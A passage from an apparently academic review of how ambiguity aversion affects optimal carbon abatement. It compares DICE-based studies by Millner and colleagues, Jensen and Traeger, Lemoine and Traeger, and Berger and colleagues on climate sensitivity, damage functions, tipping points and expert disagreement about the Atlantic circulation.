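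Abatement reduces disagreement among experts if the more pessimistic ones tend to think it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more percentage points. This would happen if experts agreed that strong abatement would probably avert the catastrophe but disagreed about what would happen with weak abatement. Abatement would increase disagreement if experts agreed that inaction was dangerous but disagreed about whether abatement would help.

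Their main result, Proposition 3, also depends on how ambiguity aversion, measured by the coefficient −φ″/φ′, changes as the planner's prospects improve. The table compares the ambiguity-averse planner's abatement with that of an expected-utility planner who weights the experts in the same way.

| As expected utility rises, ambiguity aversion | Disagreement falls with abatement | Disagreement is constant | Disagreement rises with abatement |
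|---|---|---|---|
| declines | more | more | could be either |
| stays constant | more | the same | less |
| increases | could be either | less | less |

The middle row isolates the effect of disagreement, and the middle column isolates ambiguity prudence, the willingness to invest more because the future is ambiguous. Only prudence has an effect in that column because every expert thinks abatement removes the same number of percentage points, so shifting weight between experts doesn't change its estimated benefit.

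The proposition, which Berger and colleagues state without exceptions, holds strictly only with two experts or when ambiguity aversion is mild. Suppose that three equally weighted experts put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, 60% and 80% without abatement and at 10%, 30% and 65% with full abatement, and that each probability falls linearly in between. Disagreement falls throughout as abatement increases, from a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points to about 23. Full abatement lowers the probability by 18 points on average, but by only 15 according to the most worried expert. A planner with extreme ambiguity aversion considers almost only that expert's estimates and therefore abates less than an expected-utility planner would. Variance summarizes the disagreement well, but it can mislead when the expert who is most pessimistic about catastrophe is also pessimistic about abatement.

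The model assumes that experts agree on the size of the loss. According to Berger and colleagues, the results become stronger if experts also disagree about its size. The cost of abatement is certain, and the planner pays it before the ambiguity matters, so the model leaves out the main way ambiguity aversion could reduce abatement.

### The direction and size of ambiguity prudence

Under common assumptions, prudence lowers abatement. Economists usually assume that both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion take a constant relative form, meaning that attitudes to a proportional gamble are the same at every level of consumption. Berger and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion then declines with expected utility only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. At 1 (logarithmic utility), ambiguity aversion is constant and the prudence effect disappears. Above 1, ambiguity aversion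 increases with expected utility and prudence lowers abatement. Millner and colleagues note that many economists consider values above 1 appropriate for climate policy.

The effect can be very small, however. Take the two models of catastrophe from the previous section, with probabilities of 1% and 19%, equal weights, and a fall in consumption from 1 to 0.8. Let relative risk aversion be 2, so that utility is −1/c, and let φ(x) = −(−x)¹¹. Three small measures that an expected-utility planner would value equally now differ widely:

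- A measure that cuts both probabilities by the same proportion narrows the disagreement and is worth about 19% more.
- If it cuts both by the same number of percentage points, the disagreement is unchanged and the measure is worth about 0.2% less, entirely because of prudence.
- If it works only in the optimistic model, the disagreement widens and the measure is worth about 22% less.

Prudence therefore matters far less here than where the experts disagree about the effect of abatement. Berger and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a survey in which climate scientists disagreed less at higher levels of abatement.

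In theory, these two effects don't settle whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers abatement. In 2008, Andreas Lange and Nicolas Treich studied ambiguity aversion in a two-period problem in which emissions add to a stock of pollution. Jensen and Traeger point out that even in this simple problem, ambiguity aversion can move the best policy in either direction. One reason, shown by the two undetermined cells in the table above, is that falling disagreement can raise abatement while prudence lowers it, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

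In models with more time periods, it is even harder to tell whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers abatement. Jensen and Traeger warn that uncertainty about the climate translates non-linearly into uncertainty about welfare, which can change the size and even the sign of the prudence effect. In practice, economists have to calculate the answer for each model.

### Several ambiguities at once

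Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang put ambiguity about climate sensitivity, economic damage and abatement cost into a single climate-economy model with smooth ambiguity preferences. The planner first chooses only whether to abate, and then can choose any level of abatement. According to *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the journal's publisher, KeAi, the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.49% relative to business as usual. Abatement then costs 0.80% of output, and climate damage costs another 1.46%.

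| Source of ambiguity | Best cut in emissions | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.49% | |
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% | +5.44 |
| Economic damage | 54.11% | +2.62 |
| Abatement cost | 48.79% | −2.70 |

The figures for climate sensitivity and abatement cost assume an ambiguity-aversion coefficient of 10. The effects have the signs that the theory predicts. Their sizes count against the view that ambiguity about costs is negligible, because here its effect is slightly larger than the opposing effect of ambiguity about damage. But these are numerical illustrations, and each effect depends on how wide a spread of estimates the authors assume.

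Liu and colleagues find that ambiguities about climate sensitivity and damage can reinforce each other, while those about damage and abatement cost offset each other. The combined effect is therefore not the sum of the separate effects, and the planner's beliefs about how these quantities are related can strengthen or weaken it.

A simplified calculation shows how such a relationship matters. Suppose that models differ in the damage from unabated emissions with standard deviation s_D, and in the cost of complete abatement with standard deviation s_K. If both scale in proportion to the emissions left or removed, the variance of welfare across models, measured in units of consumption, is

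(1 − a)² s_D² + a² s_K² + 2ρ a(1 − a) s_D s_K,

where ρ is the correlation between damage and cost. Ambiguity aversion pulls the planner towards the level of abatement that minimises this variance. If damage is twice as ambiguous as cost and the two are uncorrelated, that level is 80%. A planner who would otherwise cut emissions by 50% is then drawn upwards, and one who would otherwise cut 95% is drawn downwards.

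The abatement level rises to 100% when the correlation is 0.5, so that models with high damage also tend to have high abatement costs, and falls to 71% when the correlation is −0.5. In the uncorrelated case, accepting some damage and some abatement diversifies the planner's exposure. A positive correlation weakens that diversification, so the planner does better to concentrate on the less ambiguous burden, the cost of abatement.

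Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, offer evidence on whether ambiguity about damage or about abatement costs matters more. They built 100 climate-economy models from published components for population and growth, climate, damage and abatement cost, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. They then chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret aversion differs from ambiguity aversion, but the exercise is still relevant because it includes ambiguity about both costs and damage.

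Emitting too much was a much worse mistake than emitting too little. For policies that missed a model's optimum by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon in total, it made average regret about four times as high and maximum regret about fifteen times as high. The chosen policy reaches zero emissions in 2050, nearly thirty years before the policy that maximises average welfare with equal weights on all the models.

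Rennels and colleagues trace the asymmetry mainly to models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, combined with uncertainty about future population, income and emissions. Economists disagree about whether such growth effects exist, and minimax regret does not depend on how likely they are. The policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050, so the worst case alone does not explain the early date. Yet averaging regret over equally weighted models should select the same policy as averaging welfare if both use the same units and compare the same policies. Some of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from how the study measures regret or which policies it compares, rather than from regret aversion.

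## Ambiguity about climate sensitivity in DICE

Two teams have added ambiguity about climate sensitivity to versions of DICE. Millner, Dietz and Heal concluded that ambiguity aversion can greatly increase the value of cutting emissions, but Jensen and Traeger concluded that it hardly changes the optimal carbon tax. Both use the smooth ambiguity model, but they assume different damages at high temperatures, and only Jensen and Traeger let policy respond to what the planner learns.

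### Fixed emissions paths under twenty distributions

Millner and colleagues evaluate two emissions paths from the 2008 version of DICE rather than looking for the best policy. One path is business as usual, and the other is designed to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level. They run the model along each path for climate sensitivities between 1 and 10 °C, with the world saving 22% of its output throughout. Each run gives a stream of consumption per person. Each of the twenty published distributions for climate sensitivity, which they weight equally, then gives a set of probabilities for those streams.

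Computers at the time could not find the best policy for a planner who learns. The planner would have to track 59 variables, two for each distribution plus nineteen independent weights, while the leading models of this kind could handle three to five. The analysis therefore covers two extreme cases, one in which ambiguity ends after a single 30-year step and one in which it never ends. In both, emissions stay on the chosen path whatever the planner finds out.

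They measure welfare by the constant level of consumption per person that would be as good as the whole consumption path. The gain from abatement is the percentage by which it raises this level above business as usual. Relative risk aversion, η, is 2, and φ has the same form as in their insurance example, where ξ is the coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion. They treat 10 as a representative value of ξ, based on a calibration to laboratory experiments.

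Millner and colleagues also include a stricter path in their working paper, designed to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With DICE's own damage function, a utility discount rate of 0.1% a year and ambiguity that never goes away, the gains are:

| Path | Gain with no ambiguity aversion | Gain with ξ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 parts per million | 0.63% | 0.76% |
| 420 parts per million | 0.09% | 0.25% |

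Ambiguity aversion adds little to the value of either path. At a coefficient of 50, five times the representative value, it raises the gain from the 560 path by 0.13% of consumption and the gain from the 420 path by 0.16%. That makes the first gain about a fifth larger and nearly triples the second, but only because the second starts near zero. The gains rise almost linearly with the coefficient, so a coefficient of 10 would add only about 0.03% of consumption in either case. Even at 50, the 560 path beats the 420 path by half a per cent of consumption, so a planner choosing among the three paths would pick the same one with or without ambiguity aversion.

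### Weitzman's steeper damages

In the version of DICE that Millner and colleagues use, warming of T degrees destroys a share of output equal to

1 − 1 / (1 + 0.0028 T²).

They find the resulting loss of 6.5% at 5 °C hard to believe, since 5 °C is more than the difference between today's climate and the coldest part of the last ice age. Economists usually estimate the damage at about 2.5 °C and extrapolate from there with a convenient formula. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, asked how far this convention might mislead, and proposed a function that matches DICE at low temperatures but climbs much faster later:

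1 − 1 / (1 + (0.049 T)² + (0.165 T)^6.75).

(Millner and colleagues print the second coefficient as 0.16, but the losses they quote require about 0.165.)

| Warming | 2.5 °C | 3.5 °C | 4 °C | 5 °C | 6 °C | 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost, DICE | 1.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 9% | 15% |
| Output lost, Weitzman | 1.7% | 5.1% | 9% | 25% | 50% | 87% |

Data support neither curve at the right-hand end of the table.

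With Weitzman's damages and the 0.1% discount rate, Millner and colleagues find that the 560 path is worth about 20% of consumption without ambiguity aversion and more than twice as much, about 45%, with a coefficient of 10. Switching to Weitzman's damage function has a far larger effect, raising the gain without ambiguity aversion roughly thirtyfold, from 0.63% to 20%. The contrast between the two functions remains at a utility discount rate of 1.5%.

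Weitzman's steeper damage function matters so much because the twenty distributions disagree most about very high sensitivities. Those disagreements make little difference to consumption under DICE's damage function, but under Weitzman's they amount to the difference between a somewhat poorer world and one that has lost most of its output. The curvature of the utility function makes the difference in welfare larger still. The gain levels off as ξ increases because the decision rule approaches maxmin.

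Steep damages and a wide but bounded range of climate sensitivities are enough to produce these results. A fat tail in the strict sense isn't needed, since Millner and colleagues cut every distribution off at 10 °C.

The 45% is the value of an entire policy compared with two centuries of business as usual, not a premium on the carbon tax. Most people who accepted Weitzman's damages would want to abandon business as usual anyway. The calculation does not show how much further than 560 parts per million an ambiguity-averse planner should go.

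### The discount rate and the special case of η = 1

Millner and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the social discount rate, the rate at which a planner should discount future consumption. Traeger derived it, as did Christian Gollier and Johannes Gierlinger in separate work:

ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − (ξ/2) |1 − η²| σ₀².

Here δ is the discount rate on utility, μ is the average growth rate of consumption, σ² is the variance of growth within each model, and σ₀² is the variance of mean growth across models. The second term lowers the value of future benefits because richer people need them less. The third raises it because growth is risky, and the last raises it further because mean growth differs across models. Since abatement costs money now and most of its benefits come after 2100, a lower discount rate makes it more attractive.

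Under DICE's damages, the last term is tiny. Consumption grows by 1–2% a year in the simulations, and the variance across models is less than a millionth of that growth rate. With growth of 1.5%, η = 2 and ξ = 10, the second term is 3 percentage points and the last is at most 0.00002 percentage points. The formula covers one year, but if the mean growth rate stays unknown, the disagreement between models accumulates, and the last term is t times as large over a horizon of t years. Over 200 years, it reaches only about 0.0045 percentage points.

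With Weitzman's damages, the spread in growth rates relative to their mean is 10 to 100 times as large in the 22nd century. If σ₀² were 100 times as large throughout, the last term would be 0.45 percentage points a year over a 200-year horizon, enough to multiply the present value of a benefit two centuries away by about 2.5. This is only a rough guide to the simulations, because the formula values a benefit that is the same in every model. Abatement does the most good in the models with the lowest consumption, which makes it even more valuable.

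When η is 1, the last term is zero, and in the simulations too the results with and without ambiguity aversion coincide. This is a consequence of how Millner and colleagues measure ambiguity aversion. Suppose one model predicts consumption of 1 and another predicts 0.8. Ambiguity aversion multiplies the relative weight of the pessimistic model by

(1 / 0.8)^(ξ(η − 1)).

With ξ = 10, this factor is 9.3 when η is 2, 1.25 when η is 1.1, and exactly 1 when η is 1. It falls to 1 because ξ applies to proportional differences in utility, which shrink to zero as η approaches 1 in this family of utility functions. People with logarithmic utility can still be averse to ambiguity. The earlier example of two models of one catastrophe used logarithmic utility with an exponential φ, and ambiguity aversion shifted the weights.

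*Optimally Climate Sensitive Policy under Uncertainty & Learning* (Jensen and Traeger, 2013) avoids this problem by defining relative ambiguity aversion in terms of consumption rather than utility. For η above 1, their coefficient equals η + ξ(η − 1), and the last term of the discount formula becomes (coefficient − η)(1 + η)σ₀²/2, which does not vanish at η = 1. At η = 2, their coefficient is ξ + 2, so their value of 10 corresponds to a ξ of 8. The two teams' opposite conclusions therefore cannot be due merely to different values of this coefficient.

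### A planner who learns from the weather

In Jensen and Traeger's model, the planner chooses saving and abatement anew every year. Jensen and Traeger simplify DICE's representation of the oceans to keep the problem solvable. The planner starts with a normal distribution for climate sensitivity, with a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 3. The range within one standard deviation of the mean is therefore 1.3 to 4.7 °C, close to the likely range the IPCC gave in 2013. Jensen and Traeger treat each possible sensitivity as a separate model. In this respect they assume more ambiguity than Millner and colleagues, who treat the uncertainty within each of their twenty distributions as ordinary risk.

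Next year's temperature is

T_t+1 = χ_t s + h_t + ε_t,

where s is the climate sensitivity, χ_t is the effect of one extra degree of sensitivity on next year's temperature, h_t is the part that follows from this year's temperature, and ε_t is random weather. If v_t is the variance of the planner's beliefs about s and σ_T² the variance of the weather, then

1/v_t+1 = 1/v_t + χ_t²/σ_T².

Learning is slow because χ is small. If an extra degree of sensitivity raised next year's temperature by 0.02 °C, and weather caused temperature to vary with a variance of 0.042, the planner would need 35 years of observations to cut the variance of its sensitivity estimate from 3 to 1.5. More carbon in the air makes χ larger, so a planner could learn faster by emitting more.

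The planner barely changes current policy, either to wait for better information or to get it by polluting. When Jensen and Traeger raised the variance of the weather from 0.042 to 0.2, which slows learning considerably, the optimal tax for 2014 rose only from $13.2 to $13.5 a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Ambiguity aversion enters through the two terms that an earlier section introduced, pessimism and ambiguity prudence. In simplified notation, the social cost of carbon in Jensen and Traeger's 2022 draft is

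SCC = Σ β^t E[ (R₁P₁ × … × R_tP_t) × (u′(c_t)/u′(c₀)) × D_t ],

where the sum runs over future years and D_t is the output lost in year t because of one more tonne today. With V for the expected future value at a given sensitivity, and averages taken over the planner's beliefs about sensitivity,

P = φ′(V) / average φ′(V), and R = average φ′(V) / φ′(φ⁻¹(average φ(V))).

The pessimism term P is the adjusted weight on each climate sensitivity divided by its original weight. It raises the tax because a tonne of emissions does more harm at high sensitivities. R is the prudence term. Both terms build up from year to year, so they adjust damages far in the future the most.

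The discount formula splits in the same way. At η = 2, pessimism lowers the discount rate by 2ξσ₀² and prudence raises it by ξσ₀²/2, cancelling a quarter of the reduction. According to a footnote in the 2022 draft, ambiguity aversion always declines as welfare rises under these preferences, which would make prudence raise the tax. Berger and colleagues showed that it declines only when η is below 1. At the 2013 paper's value of 2, prudence lowers the tax slightly.

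### The premium on and off the optimal path

The 2013 paper separates the effect of ambiguity aversion from that of ordinary uncertainty. These are its optimal policies for 2014:

| Planner | Carbon tax, $ per tonne of CO₂ | Emissions cut |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that sensitivity is 3 °C | 10.9 | 16.0% |
| Uncertain and learning, no ambiguity aversion | 13.2 | 17.8% |
| The same, with ambiguity aversion of 10 | 13.3 | 17.8% |
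| The same, with ambiguity aversion of 50 | 13.5 | 18.0% |

Uncertainty about sensitivity raises the tax by 21%. Ambiguity aversion adds another 1% or 2%.

The 2022 draft gives similar results. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 80 adds less than $4 per tonne of carbon (about $1.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide) to the social cost of carbon in 2015. In slides presented in August 2022, Jensen and Traeger extend the range to 100 and report a premium of less than 1% to 8%, on a base of a little under $80 per tonne of carbon (about $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide). They advise practitioners to use the ordinary Bayesian model with a best-guess distribution, because the error from leaving out ambiguity is small.

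Jensen and Traeger also repeat the calculation with damages that rise with the cube of temperature, using lower levels of ambiguity aversion. They show these results only in charts and do not discuss the cubic case separately when they conclude that the premium is minor and always positive. Cubic damages are steeper than DICE's but much less steep than Weitzman's. A cubic curve that matched DICE at 2.5 °C would give losses of about 12% at 5 °C and 19% at 6 °C, compared with 25% and 50% under Weitzman's damages.

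The premium grows when the world is far from the optimal path. With DICE's damages and a coefficient of 80, it reaches 33% in some states with much more atmospheric carbon than the planner would have chosen. It comes close to 150% where carbon is very high and the planner is still very unsure about sensitivity. Those two conditions seldom occur together in the model, because high concentrations make the planner learn faster. The 150% is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a forecast for a world that fails to cut its emissions.

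### Do fixed policies inflate the premium?

Jensen and Traeger use the off-path results to explain why studies with fixed policies find larger effects. If sensitivity is high and governments do nothing, the outcome is very bad, and an ambiguity-averse planner gives it extra weight. A policy response makes the outcome less bad and reduces the differences in welfare between the models.

Their off-path calculation tests this only indirectly because, according to the August slides, the planner in those states immediately returns to the best available policy. The calculation shows that a history of high emissions raises the premium, but it doesn't show that a future failure to respond would raise it.

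Setting the two studies side by side also weakens the explanation:

| | Fixed policy (Millner and colleagues) | Optimised policy (Jensen and Traeger) |
|---|---|---|
| DICE damages | Gain from abatement rises from 0.63% to 0.76% of consumption, with ξ = 50 | Carbon tax rises by up to 8%, with a coefficient of 100 |
| Steeper damages | Gain rises from about 20% to about 45%, with ξ = 10 | Cubic damages only |

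Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies is about damages. The effects in the top row are different quantities, but both are small. Holding policy fixed does not produce a large effect with DICE's damages. The dramatic result comes from the bottom-left cell, and neither study calculates the bottom-right cell with damages as steep as Weitzman's.

A small example suggests that Jensen and Traeger's argument would still matter in that missing case. Suppose the planner cuts a share *a* of emissions today and a share *b* later, after finding out how harmful emissions are. The total loss in utility is

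D(1 − a − b)² + a² + b²,

where D is 1 or 9 with equal weight. Let φ be exponential with a coefficient of 1. The table shows how much ambiguity aversion adds to the marginal benefit of cutting emissions today.

| | No later cuts, whatever happens | Best later cuts once D is known |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts today | 80% | 6% |
| The cuts an expected-utility planner would make today | 9% | 2% |

Sensible policy either today or later removes most of the premium, because it narrows the gap between the two models' losses. The premium is 80% only if policy is bad in both periods. Business as usual under Weitzman's damage function resembles that case.

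Whether governments will respond depends on politics. Millner and colleagues defend fixed paths partly because political constraints may keep emissions away from the optimum, and analysts may still want to value the policies on offer. Jensen and Traeger doubt that the possibility of better-informed successors failing to act justifies a heavier carbon tax today. But a government that expects such a failure has good reason to take it into account, and actual policy falls well short of the DICE-2023 optimum. A realistic premium probably lies between the two extremes.

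Jensen and Traeger remark that the reason for the small effect isn't obvious, but the length of the model's time step may also contribute. Their recursive formula penalises only differences in the value that the models imply for next year. Suppose two equally weighted models differ by d in expected utility, and this difference emerges evenly over 30 years. With an exponential φ and a small d, a single penalty on the whole difference is about αd²/8, while thirty annual penalties add up to only αd²/240. Most of what the planner learns is also mixed with random weather, which the formula treats as ordinary risk. The same coefficient can thus represent a much weaker aversion to ambiguity in an annual model than in one with 30-year steps, such as that of Millner and colleagues.

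Other economists have found large effects with different preferences and kinds of damage. *Discounting the Future* (Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen, 2024) adds random climate disasters to a fairly standard model and concludes that ambiguity aversion greatly affects how much people should pay to avoid climate risk. Jensen and Traeger attribute most large premiums in models with optimised policy to decision rules that amount to infinite ambiguity aversion.

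### What the normal distribution leaves out

Jensen and Traeger acknowledge that their model has no fat tails and that fat tails might increase the ambiguity premium. They chose a normal distribution because it stays normal after each update, so a mean and a variance are enough to describe the planner's beliefs. Published estimates of climate sensitivity more often have a long upper tail, like that of a log-normal distribution. The next table compares their starting distribution with a log-normal one that has the same mean and variance.

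| Chance that climate sensitivity is above | 6 °C | 8 °C | 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| Log-normal | 5.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

The normal distribution makes a sensitivity above 8 °C about nine times less likely, and one above 10 °C more than 200 times less likely. It also gives a 4% chance that sensitivity is below zero, which would mean that carbon dioxide cools the planet, and a 12% chance that it is below 1 °C. Nearly all of the twenty published distributions make a sensitivity below 1 °C very unlikely.

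Including the missing tail would probably change little under DICE's damage function, in which even 8 °C of warming costs only 15% of output. It could change a great deal under Weitzman's damage function, and his "dismal theorem" concerns the extreme case in which such a tail dominates the whole calculation. But a normal distribution fitted to the IPCC's newer range of 2.5 to 4 °C, published in 2021, would have a variance of about 0.6 instead of 3. The penalty for ambiguity grows roughly in proportion to the variance, so the premium near the optimal path would fall to about a fifth of the one Jensen and Traeger calculated.

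## Tipping points and expert disagreement about catastrophe

In the studies of climate sensitivity, damage rises smoothly with warming. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so economists who add one to DICE treat it as an event whose probability depends on policy. Suppose the event would cost L and has probability p(a) at abatement level *a*. A small increase in abatement is then worth an extra −p′(a) × L per unit, because it makes the event less likely. A catastrophe that abatement couldn't make less likely would therefore add very little to the carbon tax, however large L was.

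Two teams have modeled such an event with ambiguity aversion. Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous tipping points*, conclude that ambiguity aversion raises the optimal carbon tax "only by a small amount", while Berger and colleagues conclude that it raises optimal abatement significantly. Their numbers are closer than these conclusions suggest, and the remaining difference comes mostly from how much damage they assume the catastrophe does and how much of the uncertainty about it they treat as ambiguity.

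### A threshold at an unknown temperature

An earlier conference paper by Lemoine and Traeger (2011), *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, gives the fullest account of how the threshold model works. In the model, there is a threshold somewhere above the 2005 temperature, and crossing it changes the climate system immediately and permanently. The planner doesn't know where the threshold is and treats every temperature from the 2005 level up to 4.33 °C above the pre-industrial level as equally likely. The average possible threshold is 2.5 °C above the pre-industrial level.

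If T_t is the expected warming this year and T_t+1 the expected warming next year, the chance of crossing the threshold in between is

h = (T_t+1 − T_t) / (4.33 − T_t),

provided that the world has not crossed it already. Going from 1.00 to 1.02 °C carries a risk of 0.6%, and going from 3.00 to 3.02 °C a risk of 1.5%. If temperature stops rising, the risk is zero.

The planner learns about the threshold only by warming the planet further. Each temperature the world passes safely is ruled out, so the remaining probability is concentrated on higher temperatures. A long period of warming without tipping therefore makes the next tenth of a degree more dangerous. In the model, the planner gets no early warning, but sees immediately when the world has tipped and chooses new policies for the new climate.

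These rules give the planner a strong reason to stop warming altogether. A tonne of carbon dioxide can trigger the tipping point only if it pushes temperature to a new high, so the benefit of further abatement drops abruptly once emissions are low enough to keep temperature constant. The planner lets temperature rise while abatement is expensive, then holds it steady for some years, and lets it fall only when abatement has become much cheaper.

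Lemoine and Traeger model four kinds of tipping point, one at a time, and the planner always knows which kind it is. The table gives the optimal carbon tax in 2015 and the chance that the world ever crosses the threshold, both without ambiguity aversion and with strong ambiguity aversion.

| Change after the threshold | Event it represents | Tax per tonne of CO₂: none | Strong | Chance of crossing: none | Strong |
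|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity rises from 3 to 6 °C | Land ice retreats faster than expected | $18 | $19 | 46% | 40% |
| Damages rise with the cube of temperature | West Antarctic ice sheet collapses | $16 | $17 | 48% | 44% |
| Other greenhouse gases add 1.5 watts per square metre | Methane escapes from hydrates | $16 | $17 | 51% | 47% |
| Carbon dioxide leaves the air 75% more slowly | Carbon sinks weaken | $13 | $13 | 61% | 61% |

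Without tipping points, the tax would be $12. The possibility of tipping raises the tax by up to 50%, and in the climate-sensitivity case it lowers the peak concentration of carbon dioxide from about 680 parts per million to below 530. A planner who was unaware of tipping points and followed the ordinary optimal policy would have a 68% chance of crossing the threshold.

Ambiguity aversion has a much smaller effect. Lemoine and Traeger set risk aversion at 2 and measure ambiguity aversion on the scale that Jensen and Traeger use, so a coefficient of 2 means neutrality. With a moderate coefficient of 9.5, taken from work on asset prices, none of the four taxes changes when rounded to the nearest dollar. Strong aversion, with a coefficient of 50, raises them by only about a dollar. It lowers the chance of crossing a tipping point by up to 6 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.2 °C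 less peak warming.

Lowering the assumed upper limit for the threshold from 4.33 to 3 °C affects the tax and the peak concentration slightly more than strong ambiguity aversion does. Lemoine and Traeger acknowledge that the scientific literature doesn't support any particular distribution for the threshold, yet their planner considers only one. The model therefore includes ambiguity about where the threshold lies but not doubt about the distribution itself.

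Knowing the threshold's location would change policy far more. In results that Lemoine and Traeger describe as only indicative, if the threshold is at 2.5 °C or higher, a planner who knows its location stops warming just short of it. A planner who knows only that the threshold's average location is 2.5 °C accepts a nearly even chance of crossing it in the climate-sensitivity case, because no affordable policy is completely safe.

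### How the aversion affects the tax

In this model, each possible location of the threshold acts as a separate probability model. For any single year, these models fall into two groups, since the world either tips or it doesn't. Let V₀ be the value of the future if the world has not tipped by next year, and V₁ its value if it has. Leaving out random weather, which has a negligible effect on policy, the planner values next year's prospects at

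φ⁻¹( (1 − h) φ(V₀) + h φ(V₁) ).

One more tonne of emissions reduces this value in proportion to

(1 − h) φ′(V₀) d₀ + h φ′(V₁) d₁ + (dh/dE) [φ(V₀) − φ(V₁)],

where E is emissions and d₀ and d₁ are the harm that the tonne does in an untipped and a tipped world.

The final term is the tonne's effect on the probability of tipping. Ambiguity aversion enlarges this term by widening the perceived gap between the futures with and without tipping. The other terms are the tonne's effects within each climate, and aversion gives more weight to the harm done in the tipped one. Lemoine and Traeger identify these as the two channels through which aversion affects policy. In the simulations, most of the effect comes through the probability of tipping. The effect within each climate matters little because the chance of tipping in any one year is small.

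The aversion enlarges that effect more when crossing the threshold is worse. If crossing is as bad as losing 1% of consumption in every later year, and the annual risk is small, the formula makes a reduction in that risk 4% more valuable with a coefficient of 9.5 and 29% more valuable with a coefficient of 50. If crossing is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, the increases are 22% and 340%.

In the climate-sensitivity case, the tipping point itself adds $6 to the tax and strong aversion adds about $1 more. Though rounded, these figures suggest a loss equivalent to around 1% of consumption or less. A loss this small is plausible even when climate sensitivity doubles, because a hotter planet still loses a modest share of output under DICE's damage function, most of the loss comes late, and the planner cuts emissions further once the world has tipped.

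Other ways of modelling a tipping point give much larger effects without any ambiguity aversion. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) also adds an uncertain tipping point to a version of DICE, and the initial social cost of carbon rises from $38 to $189 per ton of carbon, or from about $10 to $52 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The choice of tipping model therefore matters far more than ambiguity aversion, which adds about a dollar in Lemoine and Traeger's simulations.

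Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, estimated that Knightian uncertainty about tipping points raises the social cost of carbon by 12–50%, and that discovering the tipping point early would reduce this premium by 9%. But the premium is measured relative to a planner with complete information, so it includes the effect of ordinary risk and can't be attributed to ambiguity aversion alone.

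### Twelve scientists on the Atlantic circulation

Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni use real disagreement among experts instead of a single assumed distribution. Their data come from *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues, 2007), which is based on detailed interviews with twelve leading climate scientists. This system of ocean currents carries heat from the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere towards the North Atlantic. A collapse, which the study defines as a weakening of more than 90%, could raise sea level by up to a metre in parts of the Atlantic and reduce harvests and water supplies.

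The interviewers asked how likely it was that warming by 2100 would either cause a collapse or make one inevitable. Eleven of the twelve scientists answered. Three of them gave no chance of collapse at any level of warming that the question covered, and the other eight gave probabilities that rise with temperature. Warming here is relative to 2000:

- At 2 °C, four experts put the probability at 5% or more.
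- At 4 °C, three put it at 40% or more.
- At 6 °C, two put it at 90%, four at 50% or more, and six at 10% or more.

The panel included people who work with observations, evidence from past climates and computer models. Zickfeld and colleagues found that they disagreed about the relative importance of the physical processes that drive the circulation today, so it isn't surprising that they also disagreed about its future. Several were far more worried than the climate models of the time would suggest. The IPCC (2007) reported that the circulation weakened by an average of 25% by the end of the century in a collection of models. It weakened by more than half in some but collapsed in none. Part of the gap may arise because the experts also counted collapses that would become inevitable by 2100 but happen later.

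Berger and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each expert's answers. The curves differ little at low temperatures but diverge as temperature rises, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points at 6 °C. Abatement therefore reduces disagreement, and under that condition their theory predicts that ambiguity aversion raises abatement.

Some of this pattern was inevitable. Berger and colleagues set every expert's probability to zero at zero warming, and three experts stay at zero throughout, so the curves are bound to spread out as the others rise. Starting at zero is reasonable, since a collapse caused by warming requires some warming, but it means the survey's main contribution is to show how fast the disagreement grows.

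The team also checked how much of the effect comes from ambiguity prudence. They replaced the experts with artificial ones whose curves are exactly parallel, so abatement leaves the disagreement unchanged. They chose the curves so that an expected-utility planner would abate as much as before. Ambiguity aversion then hardly changed the slope of the effective probability of collapse, even with a coefficient of 20. With the real experts' answers, it made the slope noticeably steeper, and the slope determines how much a further cut in emissions is worth.

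Berger and colleagues weight the experts equally, which is hard to improve on but has no deeper justification. Zickfeld and colleagues warned that their panel was not a sample from which to estimate a quantity, that an outlier might be right, and that the experts who agreed might all be wrong. The interviews took place more than twenty years ago, so the calculation illustrates how disagreement affects policy better than it describes current expert opinion about the Atlantic.

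### A permanent loss of 20% of output

In Berger and colleagues' version of DICE, warming in 2100 determines the probability that each expert gives to a collapse. The planner gets no information about the collapse before that year, then finds out whether it has happened. If it has, the world loses 20% of output in every later year, on top of the ordinary damage from warming.

The 20% figure comes from the economist Robert Barro, who found that among past disasters that cut output by at least 10%, the average loss was about 20%. These were not climate disasters, and Berger and colleagues call the figure rather speculative.

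Their planner has separate coefficients for risk aversion and for aversion to uncertainty about the right model. A third coefficient, for preferences about the timing of consumption, stays fixed, so changing the other two doesn't change the ordinary discount rate. The planner is averse to ambiguity if the coefficient for model uncertainty is larger than the one for risk, likes ambiguity if it is smaller, and maximises expected utility if the two are equal.

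The table includes this attitude to ambiguity because it is needed to interpret the results. Additional abatement is the percentage by which cumulative emissions from 2010 to 2100 fall below the level that is optimal in DICE without a catastrophe.

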